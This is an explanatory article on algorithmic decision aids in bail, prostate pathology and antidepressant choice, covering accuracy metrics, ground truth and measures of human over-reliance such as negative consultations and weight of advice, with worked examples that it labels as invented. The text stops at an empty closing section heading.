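# AI decision aids in recidivism assessment, pathology and patient treatment, and the risk of over-relying on them

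## Decision aids in courts, pathology laboratories and clinics

A decision aid is software that gives a prediction, a flag or a recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Courts in the United States use such software to predict whether an arrested person will miss a court date or be arrested again. Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, use it to find cancer on scanned slides, and other clinicians use it to choose between treatments. Some of these programs are neural networks, and others are checklists simple enough to score by hand. Much of the research on decision aids concerns over-reliance, which means following an aid's wrong output when one's own judgment or an available check would have been better.

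### Three decisions

When police in Kentucky arrest someone, court staff have 24 hours from booking to look up the person's record, score the risk of release and, unless the person qualifies for release without a judge, get a bail decision. According to *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026), the judge receives the police citation, the defendant's history in Kentucky courts, any out-of-state record, and a report with risk scores and a recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes bail calls from 2011 to 2013 in which an officer presented the case over the phone and the judge decided within a few minutes.

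The scores now come from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that uses nine factors, most of them about criminal history. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* describes two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court hearing and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Lower scores indicate lower risk. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* lists the judge's options, which range from a signed promise to appear to a cash sum that the defendant must post in full. A defendant who cannot find the money stays in jail and may lose a job as a result. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* also lists a higher likelihood of a guilty verdict and of later crime among the harms of detention. If the judge releases someone who should have been detained, that person may harm others or miss a hearing.

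A pathologist reading a prostate biopsy examines several thin cores of tissue for cancer. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared an aid for this task called Galen Second Read. The product is now called Ibex Prostate Detect, as Clarke (2025) noted in *FDA grants 510(k) clearance to AI-powered prostate cancer diagnostic*. In the workflow that the FDA (2025) cleared, the pathologist uses the software only after calling a case benign. The software scores each slide, and if a score passes a fixed threshold, the pathologist sees a flag, the score and a heat map over the suspicious area, which can be switched off. The pathologist may then change the diagnosis, reject the flag or order more tests. Paige Prostate, an earlier aid, marks only the single point on the slide where cancer is most likely. A missed cancer can grow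 untreated, while a false alarm brings extra stains and tests and, if nobody corrects it, treatment for a disease the patient does not have.

Doctors treating depression have more than a dozen commonly used antidepressants to choose from, and matching one to a patient is still largely trial and error. Guidelines say to give an antidepressant six to eight weeks before changing or stopping it, so a poor choice can leave the patient ill for two more months, with side effects as well. PETRUSHKA, a web tool from the University of Oxford that doctor and patient use together, is meant to improve the first choice. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool presents three drugs, each with a row of five dots showing how strongly the tool recommends it and the predicted chance of the side effects the patient most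 wants to avoid. A drug's name appears only after the doctor and patient have picked it.

### From no output to an automatic rule

Albright describes a spectrum of four arrangements that differ in how much software influences a decision. They apply to pathology laboratories and clinics as well as to courts.

With *no output*, the expert works alone. This is the arrangement against which researchers compare the others.

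With *prediction only*, the expert learns how likely something is and nothing more. Kentucky's judges worked this way until June 2011. The officer on the phone could mention that a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk, and the judge was free to decide how to use this information, if at all.

With *prediction and recommendation*, the output also includes a recommended action. In June 2011 the Kentucky legislature began to recommend release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. The method for calculating risk did not change. A judge could still override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

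Under an *automatic rule*, the output settles the case and nobody decides it individually.

Predictions and recommendations usually appear on the same sheet, so the difference between them is easy to overlook. A prediction is a claim about the world that can turn out to be right or wrong. A recommendation adds a policy about how much risk is acceptable. Kentucky's scale at the time ran from 0 to 24 points, and the legislature put its line between 13 and 14. A line at 2 would have produced far harsher advice from the same predictions. Places that use the PSA face the same choice, since each must write its own matrix to turn scores into conditions of release. Medical aids can provide both predictions and recommendations. Galen's score is a prediction, while its flag is a recommendation to look at the slide again and leaves the diagnosis open. PETRUSHKA uses dots to recommend a drug and shows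 predicted side-effect figures beside them.

Automatic rules exist in all three fields, mostly for cases that look easy. Since January 2017, Kentucky's court staff have had to release many low- and moderate-risk people charged with nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanours without calling a judge. BD sells an imaging system that lets laboratories skip human review of up to 25% of cervical smear slides, those with the lowest risk. AACC's *BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler* gives their label as "No Further Review".

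Automatic rules have come to treatment more recently, and in stages. Under the terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a physician at first reviews every repeat prescription that a company's AI proposes. Once the company has met agreed benchmarks, the AI may send refills straight to the pharmacist. In October 2026 a Utah pilot went further and let Nolla Health's software write new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they have gone out. From then on, a physician spot-checks at least 10% once a month.

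An automatic rule is not a decision aid under the definition at the start, because no person makes the decision. The Utah pilot shows how gradually a decision aid can become an automatic rule. A system is a decision aid while a physician approves each prescription before it is sent, but it is an automatic rule once the physician only audits a tenth of them weeks later.

### Measuring accuracy

A few standard measures describe how often an aid is right, and one invented example can explain them. Suppose an aid puts 100 people into three bands and gives each band a probability of a new arrest. A court releases all 100 whatever their scores, and police arrest 20 of them again before trial.

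| Band | Stated chance of new arrest | People | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Medium | 20% | 35 | 7 | 28 |
| High | 44% | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| All | | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The *base rate* is the share of cases in which the event happens, here 20%. If the court treats the high band as a flag, it predicts that each person in that band will be arrested again. Of the 25 people flagged, 11 were arrested again and are true positives. The other 14 were not and are *false positives*. The nine people in the lower bands who were arrested again are *false negatives*, and the remaining 66 are true negatives. The same terms apply to biopsy slides, with cancer in place of arrest.

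*Sensitivity* is the share of real events that the aid flags (in this example, 11 of 20, or 55%). *Specificity* is the share of non-events that it does not flag (66 of 80, or 82.5%). Both are calculated from what really happened, which a judge or pathologist does not know when the flag appears. The *positive predictive value* is the useful figure then, because it is the share of flags that are correct (11 of 25, or 44%). The *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged cases in which nothing happens (66 of 75, or 88%).

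Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is a poor measure of a decision aid. The aid above gets 77 of 100 right, but an aid that never flagged anybody would get 80 right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is correct more than 95% of the time.

Predictive value also depends on the base rate. If the same aid, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, is used on a group in which only 5 people in 100 will face a new arrest, about one flag in seven will be correct. An aid that did well in a laboratory where cancer is common can therefore raise mostly false alarms in one where it is uncommon.

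All these figures except the base rate depend on the risk level at which the court starts flagging people. If it also flagged the medium band, it would catch 18 of the 20 arrests, a sensitivity of 90%, but specificity would fall to 47.5%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative, which is plainly true for bail, because the court must weigh jailing some people against harm to others.

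The *area under the curve*, or AUC, avoids the choice by measuring only ranking. It is the probability that the aid gave a randomly chosen person with a new arrest a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one, counting a tie as half. The table allows 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The person with the new arrest is in the higher band in 992 of them, and the two share a band in 426, so the AUC is (992 + 213) / 1,600, or about 0.75. Random ranking would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

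*Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed rates. In the table they match exactly: 2 of 40 is 5%, 7 of 35 is 20% and 11 of 25 is 44%. If the aid had stated 10%, 40% and 88% instead, its AUC would still be 0.75, because the order of the bands would be the same. But a judge who relied on the 88% would think the risk was twice as high as it was. A good AUC therefore does not show that the stated probabilities are accurate.

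In pathology, error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per slide or per patient. Under the FDA's definitions for Galen Second Read, a patient's case is a false positive if all its slides are free of cancer and the software flags at least one. A biopsy often yields many slides, so software that rarely flags a cancer-free slide may still produce false positives for patients fairly often.

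### Ground truth

Filling in the last two columns of the table requires knowing what really happened, which researchers call *ground truth*. The three settings differ most in their ground truth.

In bail cases, ground truth is a recorded event. For the PSA, a failure to appear is a missed hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or something similar, and a new arrest can be as little as a citation or summons. These events are stand-ins for what the public cares about, since police arrest some innocent people and never catch some guilty ones. The record is complete only when the case ends, and it exists only for people who were out of jail. Nobody can learn whether a person kept in jail would have missed a hearing or committed a crime if released. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, because the outcome is visible only for people who received one of the possible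 decisions. The invented court avoided this problem by releasing everyone, which real courts do not do.

A judge who releases the wrong person may read about it in the newspaper, but gets no sign of the mistake after jailing someone harmless. In Albright's model of judges' incentives, the public blames judges for lenient mistakes, while no one can check a harsh decision that ends in detention.

Whether a biopsy slide contains cancer doesn't depend on what anyone decides to do about it, but the usual ground truth is still an opinion. For one of the studies behind Galen Second Read, two expert pathologists read each slide independently. Where they disagreed, a third read it and the majority decided. The plan for *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* instead uses one principal pathologist's reading as the main reference, with no vote to settle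 disagreements. Pathologists differ among themselves, so an aid's measured accuracy can change from one hospital's slides to the next partly because different pathologists set the reference. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* addresses this by having one lead pathologist reread a sample from every group. The great advantage of pathology is that slides can be kept, so researchers can settle the answer before an experiment begins and then show the same slide to many readers. In routine work, whether a benign report was correct becomes known only if someone looks again or the disease appears later.

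Treatment choices are the hardest of the three to evaluate. After eight weeks, the doctor knows how the patient has done on the drug they chose together, but not how the patient would have done on the second drug in the list. A randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to treatment with or without the aid, can establish whether the aid helps on average, but not that the choice for a particular patient was a mistake. The best choice also depends on the patient's priorities. PETRUSHKA weighs relief of symptoms, the chance that the patient will stop taking the drug, and side effects. Patients may value these differently, so two patients with identical predictions may rightly choose different drugs.

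### Why researchers study the three together

In each setting, the aid goes to a trained professional who could have decided without it and who often has little time. The Kentucky judge has only a phone call in which to decide. The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) reports that PETRUSHKA takes three minutes to complete and describes clinicians in primary care, where most people with depression are treated, as pressed for time. Errors in these settings are serious enough that institutions have been reluctant to leave hard cases to software.

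Formal responsibility therefore stays with a human. The Arnold Foundation's leaflet *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* says that a judge will always make the final decision. The FDA's summary for Galen Second Read leaves the final diagnosis to the pathologist, and even in Utah's pilots a physician's name is on every prescription. Regulators count on this person to catch mistakes. When the FDA authorised Paige Prostate in 2021, it listed false negatives and false positives as the potential risks and a qualified pathologist's own evaluation of the case as one of the safeguards. That safeguard works only to the extent that the pathologist's judgment remains independent of the software's output.

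## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

To tell whether a pathologist has over-relied on an aid, a researcher needs to know what the pathologist did, whether the aid was wrong, and what the pathologist would have decided without it. The last is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe it once the pathologist has seen the aid's output, and most of the difficulties in measuring over-reliance come from this.

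### Trust and agreement

Over-reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things of another party. Trust makes people more inclined to follow advice, but they also follow it to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risk. A judge who doubts a risk score may still follow it because they fear being blamed if a released defendant commits a crime.

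Questionnaires are a weak substitute for watching what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' stated reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Officials who use one risk tool in Spain accept its score about 95% of the time. They could be deferring to the tool, the tool could be good, or they could have reached the same view unaided, so frequent agreement alone does not establish over-reliance.

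### Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

Psychologists have several names for the habits of mind that can lead to over-reliance. Much of the early work concerned aviation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished *misuse* of automation, which is relying on it too much, from *disuse*, which is neglecting it when it would help. The term *automation bias* is from the same period. In a 2012 doctoral thesis, Goddard credits it to a 1999 paper by Skitka and colleagues, while Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, credit Mosier and Skitka, whose chapter on the subject first appeared in 1996. In Skitka and colleagues' 1999 experiment, students worked on a flight simulation. On some tasks, those with an unreliable aid made more errors than those with no aid. People often followed wrong advice even after the researchers had told them the aid was fallible.

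*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The definition covers *errors of omission*, such as a pathologist missing a cancer because the software did not flag the slide, and *errors of commission*, such as a pathologist diagnosing cancer in healthy tissue because the software flagged it.

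On this definition, automation bias is a way of reaching a decision, and over-reliance is one possible result. A doctor who never looks past the aid's output shows the bias even when the aid makes no mistakes. Another doctor may over-rely without the bias, by weighing all the evidence carefully and still siding with a wrong aid. Later writers often merge the two. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, define the term as the tendency to over-rely on automation, and many experiments measure it by counting changed answers, which does not show whether the person stopped looking for evidence.

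*Automation complacency* means monitoring a system less closely when it usually works. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch an aid's errors when the aid has been reliable so far, when they are handling several tasks at once, and when their shift is ending.

*Anchoring* is the tendency for people's final judgments to shift towards a figure they have been shown, whether or not it is right. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with figures unrelated to the question. It can affect even people who reject the advice. A judge who would have put a defendant's risk of reoffending at 20% may see a decision aid's estimate of 40%, dismiss it as far too high, and still settle on 30%.

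*Under-reliance* is the opposite failure, in which someone rejects the aid when it is right and their own judgment is wrong. One cause is *algorithm aversion*, a term that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced in 2015 for people's reluctance to use algorithms, particularly after seeing them err. Research interest has moved between the two failures. Goddard wrote in 2012 that most of the literature concerned disuse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 recent experiments, of which 13 reported a measure of over-reliance and 8 a measure of under-reliance.

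### Counting cases

In the usual experiment, people make a decision, see the aid's output and can then revise their decision. If there are only two possible answers, a disagreement between the person and the aid can end in four ways. The table uses Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, as presented in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025).

| | Person follows the aid | Person keeps the first answer |
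|---|---|---|
| Aid right, person first wrong | Correct reliance on the aid | Under-reliance |
| Aid wrong, person first right | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

The scheme leaves out cases where the person and the aid agreed from the start, because the answers alone cannot show whether the person relied on the aid.

Suppose a pathologist decides whether each of 200 slides contains cancer and then sees an AI aid's output. Alone, the pathologist and the aid are each right on 160 slides, but they make different mistakes.

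| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist first right | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Pathologist first wrong | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The pathologist and the aid disagree on 60 slides. The pathologist is initially right on 30 of these but switches to the aid's wrong answer on 12. The aid is right on the other 30, and the pathologist switches to its answer on 18. The final answers are right on 166 slides: the 130 on which both were right, the 18 on which the pathologist switched to the right answer, and the 18 on which the pathologist resisted wrong advice. That is six more than either got right alone. At least one was right on 190 slides, so if the pathologist had always chosen the right answer when they disagreed, the gain would have been 30.

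Each of the 12 harmful switches is a *negative consultation*, in which a person changes a correct first judgment to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. Researchers report how common these are in several ways and calculate several other measures from the same data.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative consultations, share of all cases | harmful switches / all cases | 12/200 = 6% |
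| Negative consultations, share of the aid's errors | harmful switches / cases where the aid was wrong | 12/40 = 30% |
| Negative consultations, share of chances to be misled | harmful switches / cases where the aid was wrong and the person first right | 12/30 = 40% |
| Relative self-reliance | right answers kept against wrong advice / chances to be misled | 18/30 = 60% |
| Relative AI reliance | helpful switches / cases where the aid was right and the person first wrong | 18/30 = 60% |
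| Switching rate | all switches / all disagreements | 30/60 = 50% |
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the aid / all cases | 170/200 = 85% |

The two "relative" measures also come from Schemmer and colleagues. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas. Ideally, both measures would be 100%.

The 6%, 30% and 40% describe the same 12 mistakes, so a rate of negative consultations means little without its denominator. The share of all cases is the right figure for estimating harm in a laboratory, provided the aid errs as often there as in the experiment. It is a poor measure of how easily people are misled, because it also depends on how often the aid errs. If the aid made half as many errors and the pathologist gave way to wrong advice just as readily, this figure would drop to 3%, while mistakes as a share of the chances to be misled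 would stay at 40%.

Published rates of over-reliance are often shares of all cases, including those where the aid was right. The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues found among pathologists is a share of all aided assessments. Goddard's thesis reports that British general practitioners (GPs) switched from a right prescription to a wrong one in 5.2% of 520 simulated cases, or about 27 times. The advice was wrong in only 30% of the cases, so the GPs made this switch in about 17% of the cases with wrong advice. Their first answers were right about half the time, and Goddard assigned wrong advice at random, so there were roughly 79 cases in which a GP was right at first and then received wrong advice. The GPs switched to a wrong prescription in about a third of those cases.

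Other experimenters report accuracy when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the software's suggestion was wrong. The drop is alarming, but it isn't a rate of negative consultations. In the invented example, final accuracy is 92.5% when the aid is right and 45% when it is wrong. Part of that gap comes from the aid helping on the slides it got right, and part from the other slides already being slightly harder for the pathologist.

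The pathologist and the aid agreed on 140 slides, or 70%, before the pathologist saw the aid's output. Anyone who did not know these first answers would take the 85% agreement rate for deference. The switching rate does not account for correctness, so it would still be 50% if all 30 switches had been harmful.

Most of these measures need a first judgment, made before the person sees the aid's advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which collected one, but courts and clinics seldom record it. Asking for a first judgment may also change behaviour, since people who have committed to an answer may be less willing to abandon it. If time passes between the two judgments, some answers will change for reasons unrelated to the aid. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between the unaided and aided readings, and pathologists do not always reach the same conclusion when they read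 a slide twice.

### Weight of advice

Risk estimates need another measure, because a person can move part of the way towards a figure. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. Ignoring the advice would give 0 and adopting it would give 1.

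If the doctor treats patients whose risk is above 25%, this move halfway to the aid's estimate changes the decision from no treatment to treatment. A doctor who moves from 30% to 40% after seeing an estimate of 50% has the same weight of advice but would have treated the patient anyway. One who moves from 24% to 26% after seeing an estimate of 34% changes the decision with a weight of only 0.2. An average weight is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions the aid changed, and it doesn't show whether those changes were for the better.

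The formula also behaves badly at its edges. It has no value when the advice equals the first estimate, and it gives extreme values when the two are close. A doctor who goes from 20% to 25% after seeing 21% scores 5. Moving away from the advice gives a negative number. Researchers often replace results outside the range from 0 to 1 with the nearest limit, which, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, can distort the average. They use an alternative that always stays in range:

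|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This version ignores the direction of the change. If the doctor who started at 20% and saw 40% lowered the estimate to 15%, the result would be 0.25, the same as if the doctor had raised it to 25%.

Some researchers turn the weight into a yes-or-no measure of reliance, so the result depends on the cut-off they choose. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) shows results for an estimation task with cut-offs including 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. The doctor who moved halfway would count as relying on the advice at a cut-off of 0.01 but not at 0.99.

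How much weight is too much depends on how accurate the person and the aid are. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, and a study in which GPs gave AI estimates of cancer risk about 0.54. They also note that 0.5 is generally reasonable for well-meant, independent advice. That holds if the two sources are about equally accurate. If their errors are independent and neither is systematically too high or too low, the best weight on the advice is

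(variance of own errors) / (variance of own errors + variance of the aid's errors)

If an aid's typical error is half the doctor's, its error variance is a quarter of the doctor's, and the doctor should give its estimate a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A doctor who gave it a weight of 0.54 would be relying on it too little.

For the same reason, a positive weight is not enough to show anchoring, since people making sensible use of a good aid would also move towards its figure. Rosbach and colleagues treat the influence of the aid's figure on pathologists' final estimates as confirmation of anchoring bias. A clearer test is to show people a meaningless figure, or to vary whether they see the aid's figure before or after making their own estimate. Fogliato and colleagues varied the order in an online experiment on predicting re-arrest and found no clear difference in accuracy.

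### Relying too much and choosing badly

A person can follow an aid too often, or follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definitions of reliance mix up these two problems, and they offer a way to separate them.

One way to measure over-reliance is to treat the person's first answer and the aid's answer as two recommendations that the person must choose between. The *reliance level* is the probability that the person chooses the aid's answer when the two differ. This is compared with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the same information, knows how likely each answer is to be right in each case, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. The payoff can count a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm. People over-rely if their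 reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and under-rely if it is lower.

The calculation uses four scores, given here as correct answers in the 200-slide example:

- The *baseline* (R₀) is what one gets by always following the better of the two sources. Here both score 160.
- The *benchmark* (R) is the ideal decision-maker's score, which is 190 if the slides contain enough information to settle every disagreement.
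- The *mis-reliant benchmark* (Rᵐ) is the best possible score for someone who follows the aid exactly as often as the real person did.
- The *behavioural score* (B) is what the person achieved, here 166.

From these come two kinds of loss, each expressed as a share of the most that combining the two sources could add:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

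The pathologist followed the aid in 30 of the 60 disagreements. The ideal decision-maker would also follow it in 30, because it was right in 30, so Rᵐ is 190 and the reliance loss is zero. All of the loss comes from failing to tell good advice from bad, and this discrimination loss is (190 − 166) / 30, or 80%. By this account the pathologist doesn't over-rely, despite 12 negative consultations, because 12 missed chances to accept good advice balance them.

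The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. A second pathologist who settled every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin could expect about 160 right answers. A warning to trust the aid less would not help, because this pathologist would still be right in about half the disagreements. A third pathologist who always followed the aid would also get 160 right, and in this case Guo and colleagues' method would attribute the entire loss to over-reliance. Even so, following the aid less often would help only if the pathologist could tell when to reject it.

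The benchmark of 190 may be too high, because it assumes that a good enough reader could settle every disagreement correctly. Guo and colleagues face the same problem with real data, so they also calculate a lower benchmark. If even an ideal reader could settle only 45 of the 60 disagreements correctly from the slides, the benchmark would be 175, and the pathologist would have lost 9 cases to poor choices instead of 24.

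When Guo and colleagues applied their method to published experiments, they found that over-reliance was sometimes the smaller problem. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission test questions with AI advice. They followed the advice more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. In Fogliato and colleagues' re-arrest experiment, people did better with the aid than without it when they gave probabilities, but about as well either way when they answered yes or no.

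*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, including diagnoses of skin cancer, colonoscopy findings and predictions of re-arrest. Overall, people relied on the AI too little and were also not good enough at telling when it was right. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they gave up a correct answer in 20%. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, but people followed it in just under 30%. Averages over ten datasets can conceal over-reliance in particular groups or tasks.

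Goddard's GPs seem to have been worse at telling good advice from bad. By the same rough calculation, they followed bad advice 34% of the time when they were initially right and good advice 38% of the time when they were initially wrong, so wrong advice was almost as persuasive as right advice.

### Hard cases

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI in one of the rare cases where it is wrong. If the person's own first answer was right, this meets the definition of over-reliance, even though following the AI was sensible.

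Fok and Weld call definitions of this kind *outcome-graded*, because they depend on how the case turned out. They prefer a *strategy-graded* definition, under which following the aid is appropriate whenever the user can expect it to do better than they would. In one of their examples, an AI gives the same recommendation on two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under an outcome-graded definition, following the AI is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Bail decisions have the same problem, since two defendants with identical records and scores may behave differently after release. The problem is less serious for biopsy slides, because the cancer is already present or absent when the pathologist looks.

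The strategy-graded definition also has a weakness. If a pathologist knows only that the aid is better on average, the best policy is to follow it every time, which is reasonable in each case but catches none of the aid's errors. To do better, the pathologist has to recognise situations where the aid tends to fail. Fok and Weld compare this to photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow.

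Over-reliance is therefore best treated as a count of errors rather than a judgment of the person who made them. Whether someone was at fault depends on what they could have known, and especially on whether they could have checked the aid's advice. A pathologist can defend following a very good aid on an uncertain slide, but that choice is less defensible if an extra stain would have settled the question.

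The measured rate of over-reliance also depends on how a study counts cases where the person agrees with a wrong aid but would have made the same mistake alone, as happened on 10 of the 200 slides. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies took what they call the traditional view, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. This gives 12 + 10 = 22 cases out of the aid's 40 errors, or 55%. Another 10 studies used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which leaves out the 10 shared mistakes and gives 12 out of 30, or 40%.

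The traditional view counts too many cases as over-reliance, because the pathologist's own judgment would have been no better on those 10 slides. But the aid may still have done harm on some of them. A pathologist who was leaning towards the wrong answer might have considered ordering another test, then decided against it when the software gave the same answer. That is over-reliance, because an available check would have been better, but comparing the first and final answers wouldn't show it, since they are the same. Only a record of the pathologist's confidence or of the tests ordered could reveal it.

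If the aid's output is on screen from the start, pathologists give no answer before seeing it, so researchers can't tell the 12 negative consultations from the 10 shared mistakes. They can then give the same slides to similar pathologists without the aid. If unaided readers get 10 of the 40 slides wrong and aided readers get 22 wrong, the aid's errors account for about 12 extra mistakes, but researchers still can't tell which slides those were on.

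## How recidivism scores become recommendations

Developers of a recidivism tool start with records of people whom courts have released. They choose an outcome to predict, such as a new arrest before trial, and look for facts in the records that correlate with it. A statistical method estimates how strongly each fact predicts the outcome, and the developers convert these estimates into points. They then decide which point totals count as low or high risk.

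The developers of the PSA drew on cases from hundreds of US jurisdictions, according to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. Albright puts the dataset at 750,000 observations. The weights appear to come from logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the developers rounded the results to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

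### One defendant's scores

Suppose police in New Jersey arrest a 22-year-old man for theft. He has an earlier charge pending, missed one hearing last year, and has one misdemeanour conviction, for which he spent 30 days in jail. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the factor does not count towards that outcome.

| Factor | This defendant | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
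|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Current violent offence, aged 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Earlier conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Earlier violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
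| Missed hearing in the past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **9** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **4 out of 6** | **6 out of 6** | **No flag** |

Conversion tables turn the point totals into the results in the last row. A new-arrest total of nine or more gives the highest score, and the violence flag requires at least four points.

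Small changes in the record make a large difference to the score. If the same man had been 23, he would have had seven points for a new arrest and a score of 5. Without the pending charge, on which no court has convicted him, he would have had six points and a score of 4.

### From scores to advice on bail

*Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (New Jersey Courts, 2024) lists the twelve steps New Jersey uses to turn scores into recommendations. A check of the charge follows the PSA, and murder, human trafficking and some firearms offences lead to "No Release Recommended" whatever the scores. At step 5, a score of 6 on either scale leads to the same recommendation, so the man in the example provisionally gets it too.

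The last step is to check whether state law permits detention for his charge. If the theft is an indictable offence, New Jersey's term for a more serious crime, the recommendation stands. If it is a minor offence unrelated to domestic violence, the recommendation drops to release with a phone call and a meeting every other week.

At 23 he would have passed step 5 and reached the matrix, a grid that gives a level of release for each pair of scores. His scores of 4 and 5 would have led to release with the same fortnightly calls and meetings. For an indictable theft, then, turning 23 would have been enough to change the recommendation from detention to release.

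Other places use the same points but give different advice. Under the *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*, published by Boone County Adult Court Services, the 22-year-old's scores of 4 and 6 correspond to release with a weekly check-in. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the framework in Dane County, Wisconsin, recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without a deposit.

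Statistics settles only part of the path from old court records to advice for a judge.

| Step | Kind of choice |
|---|---|
| Counting an arrest, citation or summons as the outcome | Policy, limited by what courts record |
| Estimating how strongly each factor predicts it | Statistical |
| Leaving out race and sex | Policy |
| Rounding the estimates to whole points | Convenience |
| Grouping totals into six scores and setting the violence flag at four points | Partly statistical, partly policy |
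| Matching scores to release, monitoring, cash bail or detention | Policy |
| Making the advice stricter for certain charges | Policy and law |

The fifth row is mixed because data can show how often people with a given total were arrested again, but can't determine what rate of rearrest is too high.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the organisation that supports the PSA, urges courts in *Responsible Use of the PSA* to stop recommending detention or money bail on the basis of the scores and to drop automatic increases for serious charges. It also urges them to avoid red and orange in the matrix, because these colours can alarm decision-makers even though most released people do well. It wants judges to consult the matrix only after deciding to release someone. New Jersey's 2024 framework still has recommendations against release, automatic increases, and red and orange cells.

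According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a local team picks a level of release for each box in the grid. The team usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police. When a court first adopts the PSA, the team has no local figures on how people with each score behave. The guide calls the results "presumptive" conditions and rejects the word "recommendations" because a judge may know more about the case. The difference is small, since a presumptive condition still specifies an action, and a judge who chooses another departs from what local officials agreed.

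### Other tools and where courts use them

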